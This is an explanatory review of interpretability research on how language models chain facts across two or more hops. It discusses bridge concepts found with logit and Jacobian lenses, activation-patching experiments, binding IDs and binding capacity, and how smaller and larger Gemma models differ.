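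The bridge's visibility is a weak predictor of whether the model will be right. Across twelve tasks, it accounts for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22), and with so few tasks, r² would have to be about 0.33 to reach conventional statistical significance. The bridge looks weaker overall when the model answers incorrectly, but Khandelwal and Pavlick attribute this mostly to the mix of tasks, because within individual tasks the bridge is often clearly visible when the model fails.

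### Can one vector replace both hops?

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model takes the direct route when its training has already given the combined relation a simple geometric form. Each token has an embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network, and an unembedding, the vector that the output layer uses to score it as the next token. A task is a translation (in the geometric sense) if adding the same vector t to every source embedding x gives roughly the unembedding y of the right answer:

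> x + t ≈ y

The t that minimizes the squared error is the average of y − x over the examples. Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted t on 100 examples per task. They averaged the embeddings when a source had several tokens and used only the first token of the answer. They then measured the cosine similarity between x + t and y on the remaining examples.

The bridge is less visible in tasks that the translation fits better (r² = 0.65). This is a strong relationship even for twelve tasks, but three of them are almost the same, since each involves translating a word's opposite into a European language.

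The explanation is hard to believe for films, though it is attractive for relations that a model sees constantly. The average embedding of "Cape" and "Fear" can hardly contain the year of Scorsese's birth. A translation can also score well without distinguishing between answers. Suppose the possible answers have the unembeddings (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average, (5, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with each, so a translation t that always led to roughly that point would seem to fit almost perfectly. The unembeddings of birth years are probably close together too. Llama 3 splits 1942 into "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade, and most of the directors will have been born in the same few decades.

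Khandelwal and Pavlick also fitted translations to the single hops, and the results are consistent with this suspicion. The fit for the second hop, such as director to birth year, correlates with the bridge's visibility almost as well as the fit for the whole task (r² = 0.51), while the fit for the first hop hardly correlates (0.02). Only the second hop has the same answers as the whole task, so the correlation may have more to do with how similar the answers are than with a stored mapping from source to answer. Comparing each translation with a guess that ignores the source would help to settle this.

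### Swapping the bridge between tasks

To test whether the visible bridges affect the model's answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched activations between tasks. For example, they ran the model on a prompt for a word's opposite in German and took the activation at the layer and position where the opposite ranked highest. They then inserted it into a prompt for a different word's opposite in Spanish. If the activation carries only the bridge, the model should give the first word's opposite in Spanish, which is the type-corrected answer.

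For the opposites tasks, the original answer's score dropped by 0.95 on average, while the type-corrected answer's score rose by only 0.20 and that of the other prompt's complete answer (the German word) rose by 0.24. The patch therefore suppressed the original answer much more than it promoted either alternative, and it seems to have carried the target language, or the finished German word, along with the bridge. Hong and colleagues found a cleaner separation in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, but they patched the output of selected heads, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick replaced a whole residual-stream vector.

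The effects were smaller in tasks that go from a product to its company's chief executive or headquarters, where the company is the bridge. They were still larger for prompts with a visible bridge than for those without one, as expected if the two routes are real. Patching between the two add-and-double tasks mainly raised the other prompt's final answer, which is not evidence of a separate bridge.

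The patch always went into layer 18, at a typical position for a visible bridge, rather than at the position of each prompt's own bridge. This may explain some of the small effects. The check also can't cover the film task, because no other task in the set starts by going from a film to its director.

### Do larger models use a different route?

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis on three larger models:

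| Model | Examples with a very low or high bridge score | r² between visible bridge and accuracy | r² between visible bridge and translation fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 3B | 82% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 77% | 0.45 | 0.63 |

These numbers show no clear change in route with model size. The share of examples at the extremes is a little lower in the larger model of each family. The link between a visible bridge and accuracy weakens with size in Llama but strengthens in OLMo. An instruction-tuned version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama has values close to the original's (81%, 0.14 and 0.68).

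However, the first column adds the examples with a visible bridge to those with almost none, so it could stay the same even if the route changed completely. A model with a visible bridge in 70% of examples and almost none in 10% would get 80%, as would a model with those proportions reversed. The share of examples with a high score would be more useful, preferably on items that both models answer correctly. Each model's results currently cover only the items it can solve, so a larger model's set probably includes more obscure ones.

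The sizes are also close together. The internal analysis stops at 13 billion parameters, about half the size of the larger Gemma.

### Does "no visible bridge" mean "no bridge"?

The film task is difficult for the logit lens. The lens ranks single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick look for only the first token of the bridge. For Martin Scorsese, that is probably "Martin", which is unlikely to rank highly even when the model represents that particular director. An English opposite is usually one common word, which the lens can find much more easily. The difference in results between the two tasks may therefore be partly due to names being harder to detect than ordinary words.

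The correlation between translation fit and the visibility of the bridge also depends on the decoder. Its r² is 0.65 with the logit lens but 0.30 with the token-identity patchscope, which is just short of significance for twelve tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the logit lens may be better suited to finding these bridges. The stronger correlation may also be partly an artifact of measurement, since the logit lens and the translation fit both use the model's unembeddings.

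A newer decoder can find bridges much earlier in the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which allows for the way later layers transform an activation:

> scores at layer ℓ = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

As before, h_ℓ is the residual-stream vector, W_U is the output matrix, and "norm" is the model's rescaling step. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer at the same and later positions, averaged over a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues also confirmed that, on questions with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer without first showing that step.

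*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using questions that ask for the capital of the state or country containing a given city. At the name of an American city, the state was typically among the Jacobian lens's top five words from layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. For cities outside the United States, the country appeared from layer 15 with the Jacobian lens and from layer 24 with the logit lens. Because the bridge did eventually appear with the logit lens, Khandelwal and Pavlick's method, which takes the best rank at any layer, would probably have detected it too.

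For world cities, the model evidently responded to the country when naming the capital. When Zahedi and colleagues used directions from the Jacobian lens to replace the country at the city's name, the model gave the new country's capital 98% of the time. Replacing the city itself in the same way worked only 85% of the time, and random changes never worked. The order in which words become readable can therefore be misleading about the model's route. At the last position in the prompt, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks like a memorized link from city to capital.

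This shows that the model can use the country, but it may not normally do so. The edit added four times as much of the new country as it removed of the old one. Such a strong signal could override a direct link between city and capital that the model usually relies on most.

The Jacobian lens can also miss concepts that a model uses. In one-hop tasks that asked for a word's opposite or its French translation, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the whole vector at the word's position with the one from a prompt containing a different word. The model then gave the new word's answer in 80% to 88% of cases, so the vector must have contained the information needed for the answer. Yet the lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own position in layer 4, and edits along the lens's directions succeeded at most 7% of the time.

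A bridge concept may also be readable in the network even though the model reaches its answer some other way. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar case when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, passages in languages such as Spanish. The name of the language was readable in the network whatever they then asked the model to do. When they asked for a famous author in that language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the network changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish despite the same replacement.

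Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all the questions, such replacements made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They took effect in earlier layers than direct replacements of the answer, which suggests that the model formed the bridge before the answer. The remaining trials are hard to interpret because the model may have answered without the bridge, or the edit may have been too weak or captured only part of the bridge.

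### Two routes to Austin

The clearest evidence that both routes can operate on one prompt comes from Anthropic. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes this sentence:

> Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is

The answer is Austin and the bridge is Texas. Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's MLP blocks with 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognizable concept. They then mapped how strongly the features active on this prompt influence one another. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate others that make the model say a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". But Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features. The researchers conclude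 that real two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" a shortcut.

They tested the two-step path in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, it answered "Sacramento". The shortcut alone was therefore too weak to keep "Austin" as the top answer after this swap.

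The evidence for the shortcut is weaker because it comes from the map of the replacement model, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly. The experiments also don't show how much each route contributes in an ordinary run. Lindsey and colleagues chose the example because their method worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example therefore shows that both routes can coexist, but not how often they do.

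*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also supports the two-step path, using an open model. It traced the same prompt through individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 23 neurons selected from 257 influential ones fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. This also suggests that the direct route alone could not produce the answer, unless the suppression was strong enough to directly reduce the model's preference for "Austin".

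Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where none of the steps they describe involves Texas. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they worked backward from the answer to find which signals cause each attention head to attend where it does. An MLP block in layer 17 prepares the final position for a geographical association. A head in layer 18 then attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the final position.

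The method can't show that the small Gemma takes the direct route where larger models go through Texas, because it doesn't trace what makes an MLP block produce its output, and the model most likely looks up a city's state in MLP blocks. The model could have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin at the position of "Dallas", before the head in layer 18 copied the result. In Gemma 3 4B, Zahedi and colleagues found that editing the state at that position produced the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same edit succeeded in at most 8% of cases at the last position, where "Texas" was also readable.

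That last result seems to conflict with the bridge heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which affect the answer from the final position. The models and prompts differ, so both results could be right. The edit may also have failed for a technical reason. Zahedi and colleagues found that Jacobian-lens directions work badly for changing what the last position produces. On the Dallas question, the edit made the model output "California", as if the edit had inserted a word to output rather than a state to reason about.

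The Dallas question also mentions the state, while Khandelwal and Pavlick's film prompts don't mention directors. Repeating their analysis with "the birth year of the director of" in the prompt would show whether models take the direct route because of the facts themselves or because of how the question is worded.

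## How do models chain facts that are written in the prompt?

Guo and colleagues give the clearest account of how a model can chain facts from its prompt. They trained a tiny three-layer transformer and traced its method through every layer. It is much less certain that large language models use the same method. They do keep track of which name goes with which fact, and researchers have studied how they do this in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

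### Five chains and three layers

Each training sequence contains five chains, and each chain has two links, A → B and B → C. The sequence ends with one of the As, and the model has to give the matching C. Links from different chains are randomly interleaved, but within each chain A → B always comes before B → C. The symbols come from a vocabulary of 30 and change roles from one sequence to the next, so memorizing pairs doesn't help.

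The transformer has three layers, each with one attention head. Skipping its MLP blocks made almost no difference to its accuracy at any stage of training, so the three heads account for nearly all of that accuracy.

Two chains are enough to show the method:

> Ann → Bea. Dan → Eve. Bea → Cal. Eve → Fay. Ann → ?

If the arrow means "is the mother of", the question asks for Ann's grandchild, who is Cal. In each link, the name before the arrow is the parent and the name after it is the child. The fully trained model answers in three steps:

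1. In layer 1, each child's position attends to the parent just before it and copies that name. The first "Bea" now also holds "Ann", "Cal" also holds "Bea", and "Fay" also holds "Eve".
2. In layer 2, the final position, which contains the query "Ann", attends to the child that holds a copied "Ann". This is the first "Bea", so the head copies "Bea" to the final position.
3. In layer 3, the final position attends to the child that holds a copied "Bea". This is "Cal", and the model outputs it.

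Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query. It works only if each position keeps its own name separate from the copied one. Otherwise, the layer-2 head couldn't tell Ann's own position from her child's. In the measurements, the copied vectors are less similar to the original token vectors than two random vectors of that length typically are, so the two names can share a position without interfering.

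### Guessing comes first

Early in training, by about step 400, the model can narrow the answer to the five possible ends, but it gives them roughly the same probability, so it is right about a fifth of the time.

It can recognize an end because a bridge appears twice, once as a child and once as a parent, while an end appears only as a child. In layer 2, each child's position attends equally to all the parents so far and collects their names. In layer 3, the final position attends equally to all the children. The information it takes from each child raises the score of that child's own name and lowers the scores of the parents collected there. In the two-chain example, this gives:

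| Name | Positions that raise its score | Positions that lower its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | None | Bea, Eve, Cal, Fay |
| Dan | None | Eve, Cal, Fay |
| Bea | Bea | Cal, Fay |
| Eve | Eve | Fay |
| Cal | Cal | None |
| Fay | Fay | None |

For Bea and Eve, the increases and decreases roughly cancel out. Cal and Fay are left tied because this method doesn't depend on which name the question mentions.

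Guo and colleagues checked this by applying the logit lens to what the ends contribute in layer 3. At step 400, an end raised its own logit by 7.14 and lowered those of earlier bridges by 1.55 on average. It had almost no effect on later bridges, so the model was responding to the order of the prompt rather than to a memorized list of bridges. The figures had risen to 11.50 and 4.80 by step 2,000, when the model was following the chains, so training seems to have added the new method without removing this part of the old one.

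The paper is inconsistent about layer 1 at this stage. According to the main text, the layer already copies each parent to its child, but the appendix describes it as attending equally to all earlier tokens at step 400. Guessing could work under either description, since layer 2 can recognize parents by their positions. But the discrepancy matters for what happens next, because the first step of the sequential query is already in place only if the main text is right.

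### Why accuracy jumps

At around step 800, accuracy rises abruptly, and it soon approaches 100%. Guo and colleagues attribute the slow early progress to guessing and the jump to the sequential query. To test this, they built a model with only three parameters, each of which stands for one step of the sequential query:

- α is how strongly a child attends to its parent in layer 1.
- β is how strongly the query attends to the matching bridge in layer 2.
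- γ is how strongly the query attends to the matching end in layer 3.

A simplified version of the attention formula turns these into weights. If one item has a score of u and M others have a score of 0, the item's share of the attention is

> S(u, M) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + M)

The three weights and the loss (the error that training reduces) are then

> w₁ = S(α, N)
>
> w₂ = S(β w₁, 2N)
>
> w₃ = S(γ w₁ w₂, 2N)
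>
> loss = −log S(30 w₃, V)

where N reflects the length of the sequence and V is the size of the vocabulary. Each step depends on the ones before it, and this is why learning starts so slowly. If N is 23, the sequence length in the main experiment, and all three parameters are 0, then w₁ is about 0.04 and w₂ about 0.02. Raising γ from 0 to 1 would increase the score in layer 3 by less than 0.001, so training has almost no reason to raise it. As w₁ and w₂ grow, γ has more effect, and each improvement makes the others more worthwhile.

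The three-parameter model cannot guess. If guessing causes the early progress, that progress should disappear in the simulation, and if the sequential query causes the jump, the jump should remain. Both predictions held. The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps, then fell suddenly as all three parameters rose together. This result fits better with the appendix, which describes layer 1 as not yet copying parents at step 400.

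The simulation shows that a sequential query is enough to produce a jump. Another method that needs three heads to work together would probably produce one too, so the evidence that this transformer uses a sequential query comes mainly from its attention patterns. After training, the query attends almost entirely to the correct bridge in layer 2 and the correct end in layer 3.

### How many layers does a longer chain need?

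A sequential query needs one layer for copying and one for each hop, so k hops need k + 1 layers. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports a similar layer-by-layer lookup in models that learned the facts during training.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a faster construction, which joins links before the question arrives. Guo and colleagues call its two-hop version a double induction head. Layer 1 copies parents to children as before. In layer 2, "Cal", which holds a copied "Bea", attends to the earlier "Bea" and copies "Ann" from it. "Cal" now holds its grandparent's name, so the query "Ann" can find "Cal" directly in layer 3.

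In a longer chain, each additional layer can join two stretches that earlier layers have already joined, which doubles the distance covered. The construction needs ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down:

| Hops | Layers for a sequential query | Layers when joining links in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

Guo and colleagues note that their transformer learned the sequential query even though the other method is more efficient in theory. But the two methods need the same number of layers for two hops, so the result doesn't show which one a model would learn if layers were limited.

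Sanford and colleagues tested this. Their models had 500,000 to 5 million parameters and read strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet. A hop goes from a letter to the letter that followed its previous occurrence. In the string "baebcabebdea", for example, the final "a" leads to "b" after one hop and to "c" after two. The six-layer model did well on every length up to 16 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the four-layer model up to 4. At one hop per layer, six layers would allow only five hops. The attention patterns also resembled the construction, so small transformers can learn to join links in advance, at least when trained on nothing else.

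This affects where researchers should look for a bridge. In a sequential query, "Bea" reaches the final position, much as the country does in the Gemma puzzles. If "Cal" has already picked up "Ann", the model doesn't need "Bea" for the query. An experiment that patches only the final position could then wrongly suggest that the model skipped the bridge.

Some larger transformers seem to combine facts as they read. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used family stories with 2 to 10 hops. In a two-hop story, for example, Max is Tom's son, Ruth is Max's sister, and the model has to work out how Ruth is related to Tom. They changed one relation in a story and ran the model, restoring the original activation at one position and layer at a time to see where information about that relation had gone. In GPT-2 and Pythia models fine-tuned on 1,000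 such stories, information about earlier relations had moved into later relation words before the model reached the question.

When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned only the attention heads, the models also handled stories of 11 to 15 hops, longer than any in training. Models with all their parameters fine-tuned spread the computation over more of their layers but did worse on the longer stories. Curth and colleagues suggest that these models had no layers left for extra hops.

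The evidence from models without this fine-tuning is weaker. In several of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, the right answer began to appear a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also answered poorly, so there was less to detect. The stories also contain no unrelated people, so a model can combine the relations in order without working out which sentences belong together, the main difficulty in the five-chain task.

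### Do 7-billion-parameter models do the same?

Guo and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B with ordinary sentences on several topics. One template places a species in a genus and the genus in a family, and another gives a person's home and the language spoken there. The model could answer when the prompt contained only one such chain of facts. Adding an unrelated chain cut the probability of the correct answer by about half, regardless of topic. The correct answer and the end of the unrelated chain were then about equally likely, and the model did no better at telling them apart when the prompt contained more chains.

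The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 prompts, each with one relevant chain and one distracting chain. They predicted that if the model learned a sequential query from this training, it would also handle more distractors, because matching names works however many other chains there are. As predicted, the fine-tuned model gave the right answer a high probability even with five chains in the prompt.

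This evidence is only behavioural, and Llama could have produced the same results by other methods. Before fine-tuning, it may have recognized the ends by their type. In the language template, for instance, only the ends are languages, so the model could narrow the answer to two candidates without cancelling bridges. After fine-tuning, it could be joining the links in advance, which would also generalize to five chains. Tracing its attention heads, as the researchers did in the three-layer model, would help distinguish these possibilities.

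Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 7B behaved much like Llama 2 when the prompt contained one distracting chain. With more distracting chains, the Llama and Qwen models favoured the correct end over the distracting ones, while OLMo gave it a lower probability. Guo and colleagues suggest that the two stronger models are close to the abrupt change seen in the small transformer. The models might equally be using a different method that improves gradually.

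The paper concludes that the mechanisms generalize across scales, but it only partly tests this. The four language models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The perfect two-hop scores in *ImplicitHop* show that some larger models are no longer guessing, but not how they chain the facts.

### Keeping the pairs apart

In the five-chain task, each child comes immediately after its parent, so an attention head can link them by position alone. In ordinary sentences, other words come between a name and its fact, so a model needs a more flexible way to record which name goes with which fact (the binding problem).

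*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models attach matching labels, called binding IDs, to the two members of a pair, such as a person and a country. In the paper's main task, a model might be told that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then be asked which city Bob lives in. This two-hop question requires one fact from the prompt (Bob is paired with Thailand) and one from memory (Thailand's capital is Bangkok).

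If the pairs are numbered k = 0, 1 and so on, the proposal is that

> activation at name k = vector for the name + name label k
>
> activation at country k = vector for the country + country label k

To answer, the model finds the country whose label matches Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt tested how the 30-billion-parameter version of LLaMA matches two people to their countries. When they replaced the activation at one country with the activation at a country from another prompt, the answer changed for the matching person but not for the other. Changing the position information so that the two people appeared to have traded places had almost no effect, so the match didn't depend on where the words stood.

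They also swapped the labels directly. They estimated the difference between label 0 and label 1 by averaging over many prompts, then added it to one activation and subtracted it from the other. These are the percentages of answers that still followed the original pairing:

| Labels swapped | Questions about person 0 | Questions about person 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
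| Names only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels reverses the pairs, and swapping both restores them. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher, so the effect depends on the vector's particular direction.

The labels are partly interchangeable between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, accuracy on the capitals task was 88% with its own labels, 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with labels from a task about short biographies. Chance would give 33%. Binding IDs are common but not universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

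These labels alone are not enough to chain facts. "Bea" appears in one pair with Ann and in another with Cal, and the two mentions would have different labels. To get from one pair to the other, the model still has to match the mentions by name, as the sequential query does.

A prompt may also state several kinds of relation. Bea might be Cal's mother and Dan's boss, and the model must follow only one of these links. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep one index for the entity and another for the relation, which together form a kind of grid. A linear probe can read both indices. The five-chain task doesn't require a relation index, because all its links are of the same kind.

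### Finding a pair in a long list

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied lists of up to twenty and found that models use three kinds of information to find the right pair. Their patching experiments use two prompts like these:

> Normal prompt: Ann–tea, Ben–jam, Cleo–rice, Dev–soup. What does Dev like?
>
> Other prompt: Ben–tea, Ann–rice, Cleo–jam, Dev–soup. What does Ann like?

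The right answer to the normal prompt is soup. The researchers replaced the residual stream at its final position with the one from the other prompt, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the activation carries:

| What the activation carries | New answer |
| --- | --- |
| The position of the pair (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Tea |
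| A pointer to the answer (rice) | Rice |

Earlier studies emphasized position. In a list of twenty, position largely determined the answer when it indicated a place near the beginning or end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring places in the list. The name and the pointer are more precise and help the model choose among the neighbours. A formula combining all three predicted Gemma 2 2B's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every answer was equally likely.

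The model needs the pointer because a token cannot attend to later tokens. If the prompt says that Ann likes tea, the position of "tea" can hold a copy of "Ann", but the position of "Ann" cannot hold a copy of "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who likes tea?", the model therefore needs another way back to "Ann". The questions in the five-chain task always go in the easy direction, from parent to child.

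A patch that produces "rice" might just carry the answer itself. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second prompt whose answer didn't appear in the first. Patching its activation into the first prompt before the retrieval layer didn't produce that answer, as expected if the activation holds a pointer, since the first prompt contains nothing for it to point to. Patching one layer later did produce the answer.

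The same mix appeared in nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, including Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion. So the basic way of finding a pair doesn't seem to change with size, at least on the two tasks that all nine models did. But these tasks need only one lookup, while a two-hop question needs a second that starts from the bridge the model has just found. That second lookup may not use the same mix.

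Long prompts also weaken these signals. With 10,000 tokens of filler added to the list, Gemma 2 2B lost nearly all position information for the first half of the list, except for the first item, and the name in the question had less influence. This might help explain why 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of the 8-billion-parameter models' advantage in *Physics of Language Models*.

Model families may also differ in the details. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found small groups of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that update a pair when the prompt describes a change. In Gemma, the binding information is visible in both the heads' queries and the keys they are matched against. In Llama, it is mainly in the keys.

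### Does binding improve with size?

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families. Swapping the IDs also worked more reliably in larger models, which suggests that these models represent the pairs more cleanly. These comparisons used only three pairs.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many pairs a model can handle. They listed a number of pairs, added some filler and asked about one of them. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway to chance grew with the parameter count N:

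> K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

Doubling the parameters would therefore multiply capacity by about 1.8. The fit is fairly loose (R² = 0.73) and uses only eleven models from four families.

A coarser test covered models with up to 12 billion parameters. It recorded the smallest number of pairs, among those tested, at which recall fell below the halfway point, up to a maximum of 24:

| Pythia model | Pairs | Qwen2.5 model | Pairs |
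| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410 million | 3 | 0.5 billion | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 1.5 billion | 10 |
| 2.8 billion | 6 | 3 billion | 24 |
| 6.9 billion | 4 | 7 billion | 16 |
| 12 billion | 4 | | |

Pythia's capacity hardly improved as the model grew 29-fold, so size alone doesn't guarantee a higher capacity. This finding is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's result, because a larger Pythia model could label three pairs more cleanly and still fail with six. The median capacity was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer ones. The groups overlap, and OPT-6.7B, from the older group, reached the maximum of 24.

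Newer models may also be able to use bindings in more ways. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models store information about the current and previous entities in nearly perpendicular directions, but that the models it examined made only limited use of the information about the previous entity. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could do a task where this limitation matters. Their success could be due to size, training or both.

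The training data can determine whether binding IDs develop. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". When they then swapped the labels, the answer changed as expected in only 23% of cases for models trained with a vocabulary of five symbols, but in nearly all cases for models trained with larger vocabularies. An MLP network with no attention also reached 100%, so attention isn't essential for this.

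On a related task, copying a pattern such as ABA or ABB, Li and Webb found that a model can change its method while still answering correctly. With a vocabulary of 100 symbols and two rules, a model that had just reached 95% accuracy changed its answer as expected in only 5% of cases when they swapped its representation of the rule. That figure rose sharply with much more training. In the five-chain task, by contrast, accuracy jumped when the method changed.

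## What differs inside smaller and larger models?

Like the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the 2-billion-parameter version has a few attention heads that seem to carry information about the country to the final comma. In the smaller model, these heads affect the answer less and separate countries less cleanly. Size may not be the reason, because Google also trained the two models differently. The smaller model also often fails the puzzles, which could weaken the measurements whatever causes the failures.

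### The smaller Gemma

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* gives the smaller model's accuracy with 20 examples in the prompt:

| Source | Answer is a capital | Answer is a telephone code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| City | 71.67% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.83% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.67% | 23.33% |

All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 120. If the sample was 120 prompts, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

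Missing facts don't fully explain these scores. Suppose the model always answers by finding the country and then looking up its capital or code. It solves 57.5% of the university-to-code puzzles, so it must find the country for at least that share of the universities. Similarly, it must know at least 71.67% of the capitals. If finding the country and knowing the capital are independent, it should solve at least 41% of the university-to-capital puzzles, but it solves only 26%. By the same reasoning, it should solve at least 38% of the landmark-to-code puzzles, but it solves only 23%.

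The model may infer the wrong pattern from the examples. "University of Tokyo, Tokyo" fits both "the city the university is in" and "the capital of the university's country". A number after a landmark might be a year or a height.

Hong and colleagues report one patching experiment on this model, in which they patched from university-to-code prompts into city-to-capital prompts. As in the larger model, only a few pairs of heads had much effect. The strongest were heads 4 and 5 in layer 15, and heads 0 and 1 in layer 22. These heads scored much lower than the best heads in the 27-billion-parameter model, and their outputs showed noticeable but noisy grouping by country.

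From this, Hong and colleagues conjecture that larger models have more specialized components for processing concepts, as long as they are well trained. They add that this specialization probably makes the models more accurate.

In the revised abstract, the researchers instead emphasize that both small and large models can disentangle and use concepts learned from a prompt. The two statements are compatible, because a small model could do this less well than a large one. "Small" may also refer to the tiny transformers that the researchers trained themselves.

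### What else differs between the two Gemmas

Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024), shows how much changes between the two models besides the number of parameters:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 26 | 46 |
| Length of the residual-stream vector | 2,304 | 4,608 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 32 |
| Attention heads in total | 208 | 1,472 |
| Head size (numbers per head) | 256 | 128 |
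| Training text | 2 trillion tokens | 13 trillion tokens |
| Training method | Distillation | Ordinary next-token prediction |
| Score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test | 60.4 | 83.7 |

In distillation, a model learns to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to each possible next token. This gives it more information per token than the text alone does. In Google's test, distilling a 2-billion-parameter model over 500 billion tokens raised its average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. So distillation probably makes up for some of the smaller Gemma's disadvantage in training text.

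According to *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026), distillation late in pretraining helps reasoning more than recall. If the same is true of distillation throughout pretraining, the smaller Gemma may be better at combining facts, and worse at remembering them, than its accuracy on the puzzles suggests.

The amount of training text could also affect how specialized the heads become. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained a small version of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations emerged sharply once the dataset was large enough, even though the model's size stayed the same.

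Catteau and colleagues also analysed a simplified attention model mathematically. Its heads learn the strongest patterns in the data first and need more data to learn weaker ones. If carrying a country to the end of a list is one of the weaker patterns, the larger Gemma's additional 11 trillion tokens might have sharpened its bridge heads even if its size had no effect.

Whether the smaller Gemma was short of data depends on the measure. It was trained on about 765 tokens per parameter, against 480 for the larger model. But in the simplified model, the relevant measure is the amount of data relative to the length of the token vectors, and by that ratio the larger Gemma had about three times as much data as the smaller one. The simplified model has a single attention layer and may not apply to Gemma at all, but it shows that counting tokens per parameter doesn't settle the question.

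The number of heads may matter too. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) describes an experiment that added heads to a model while keeping its total width at 512. The heads' attention patterns became more distinct, rising from 0.42 to 0.85 on a measure where 1 is the most distinct, but the model's loss improved by only about 2%. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reports a similar effect in a theoretical model, where some heads specialize more when there are more of them.

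Each layer of the larger Gemma has 32 heads, compared with 8 in the smaller one, so the larger model's heads might be more specialized simply because there are more of them. Google could have reduced this difference by making the smaller model's heads the same size as the larger model's, which would have given it 16 heads per layer at the same total width.

### How low accuracy affects the measurements

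The smaller model gets 57.5% of the university-to-code prompts right and 71.67% of the city-to-capital prompts. The paper doesn't mention excluding prompts that the model got wrong from the patching experiment. If the experiment used all the prompts, the model would have answered both correctly in only about 41% of pairs.

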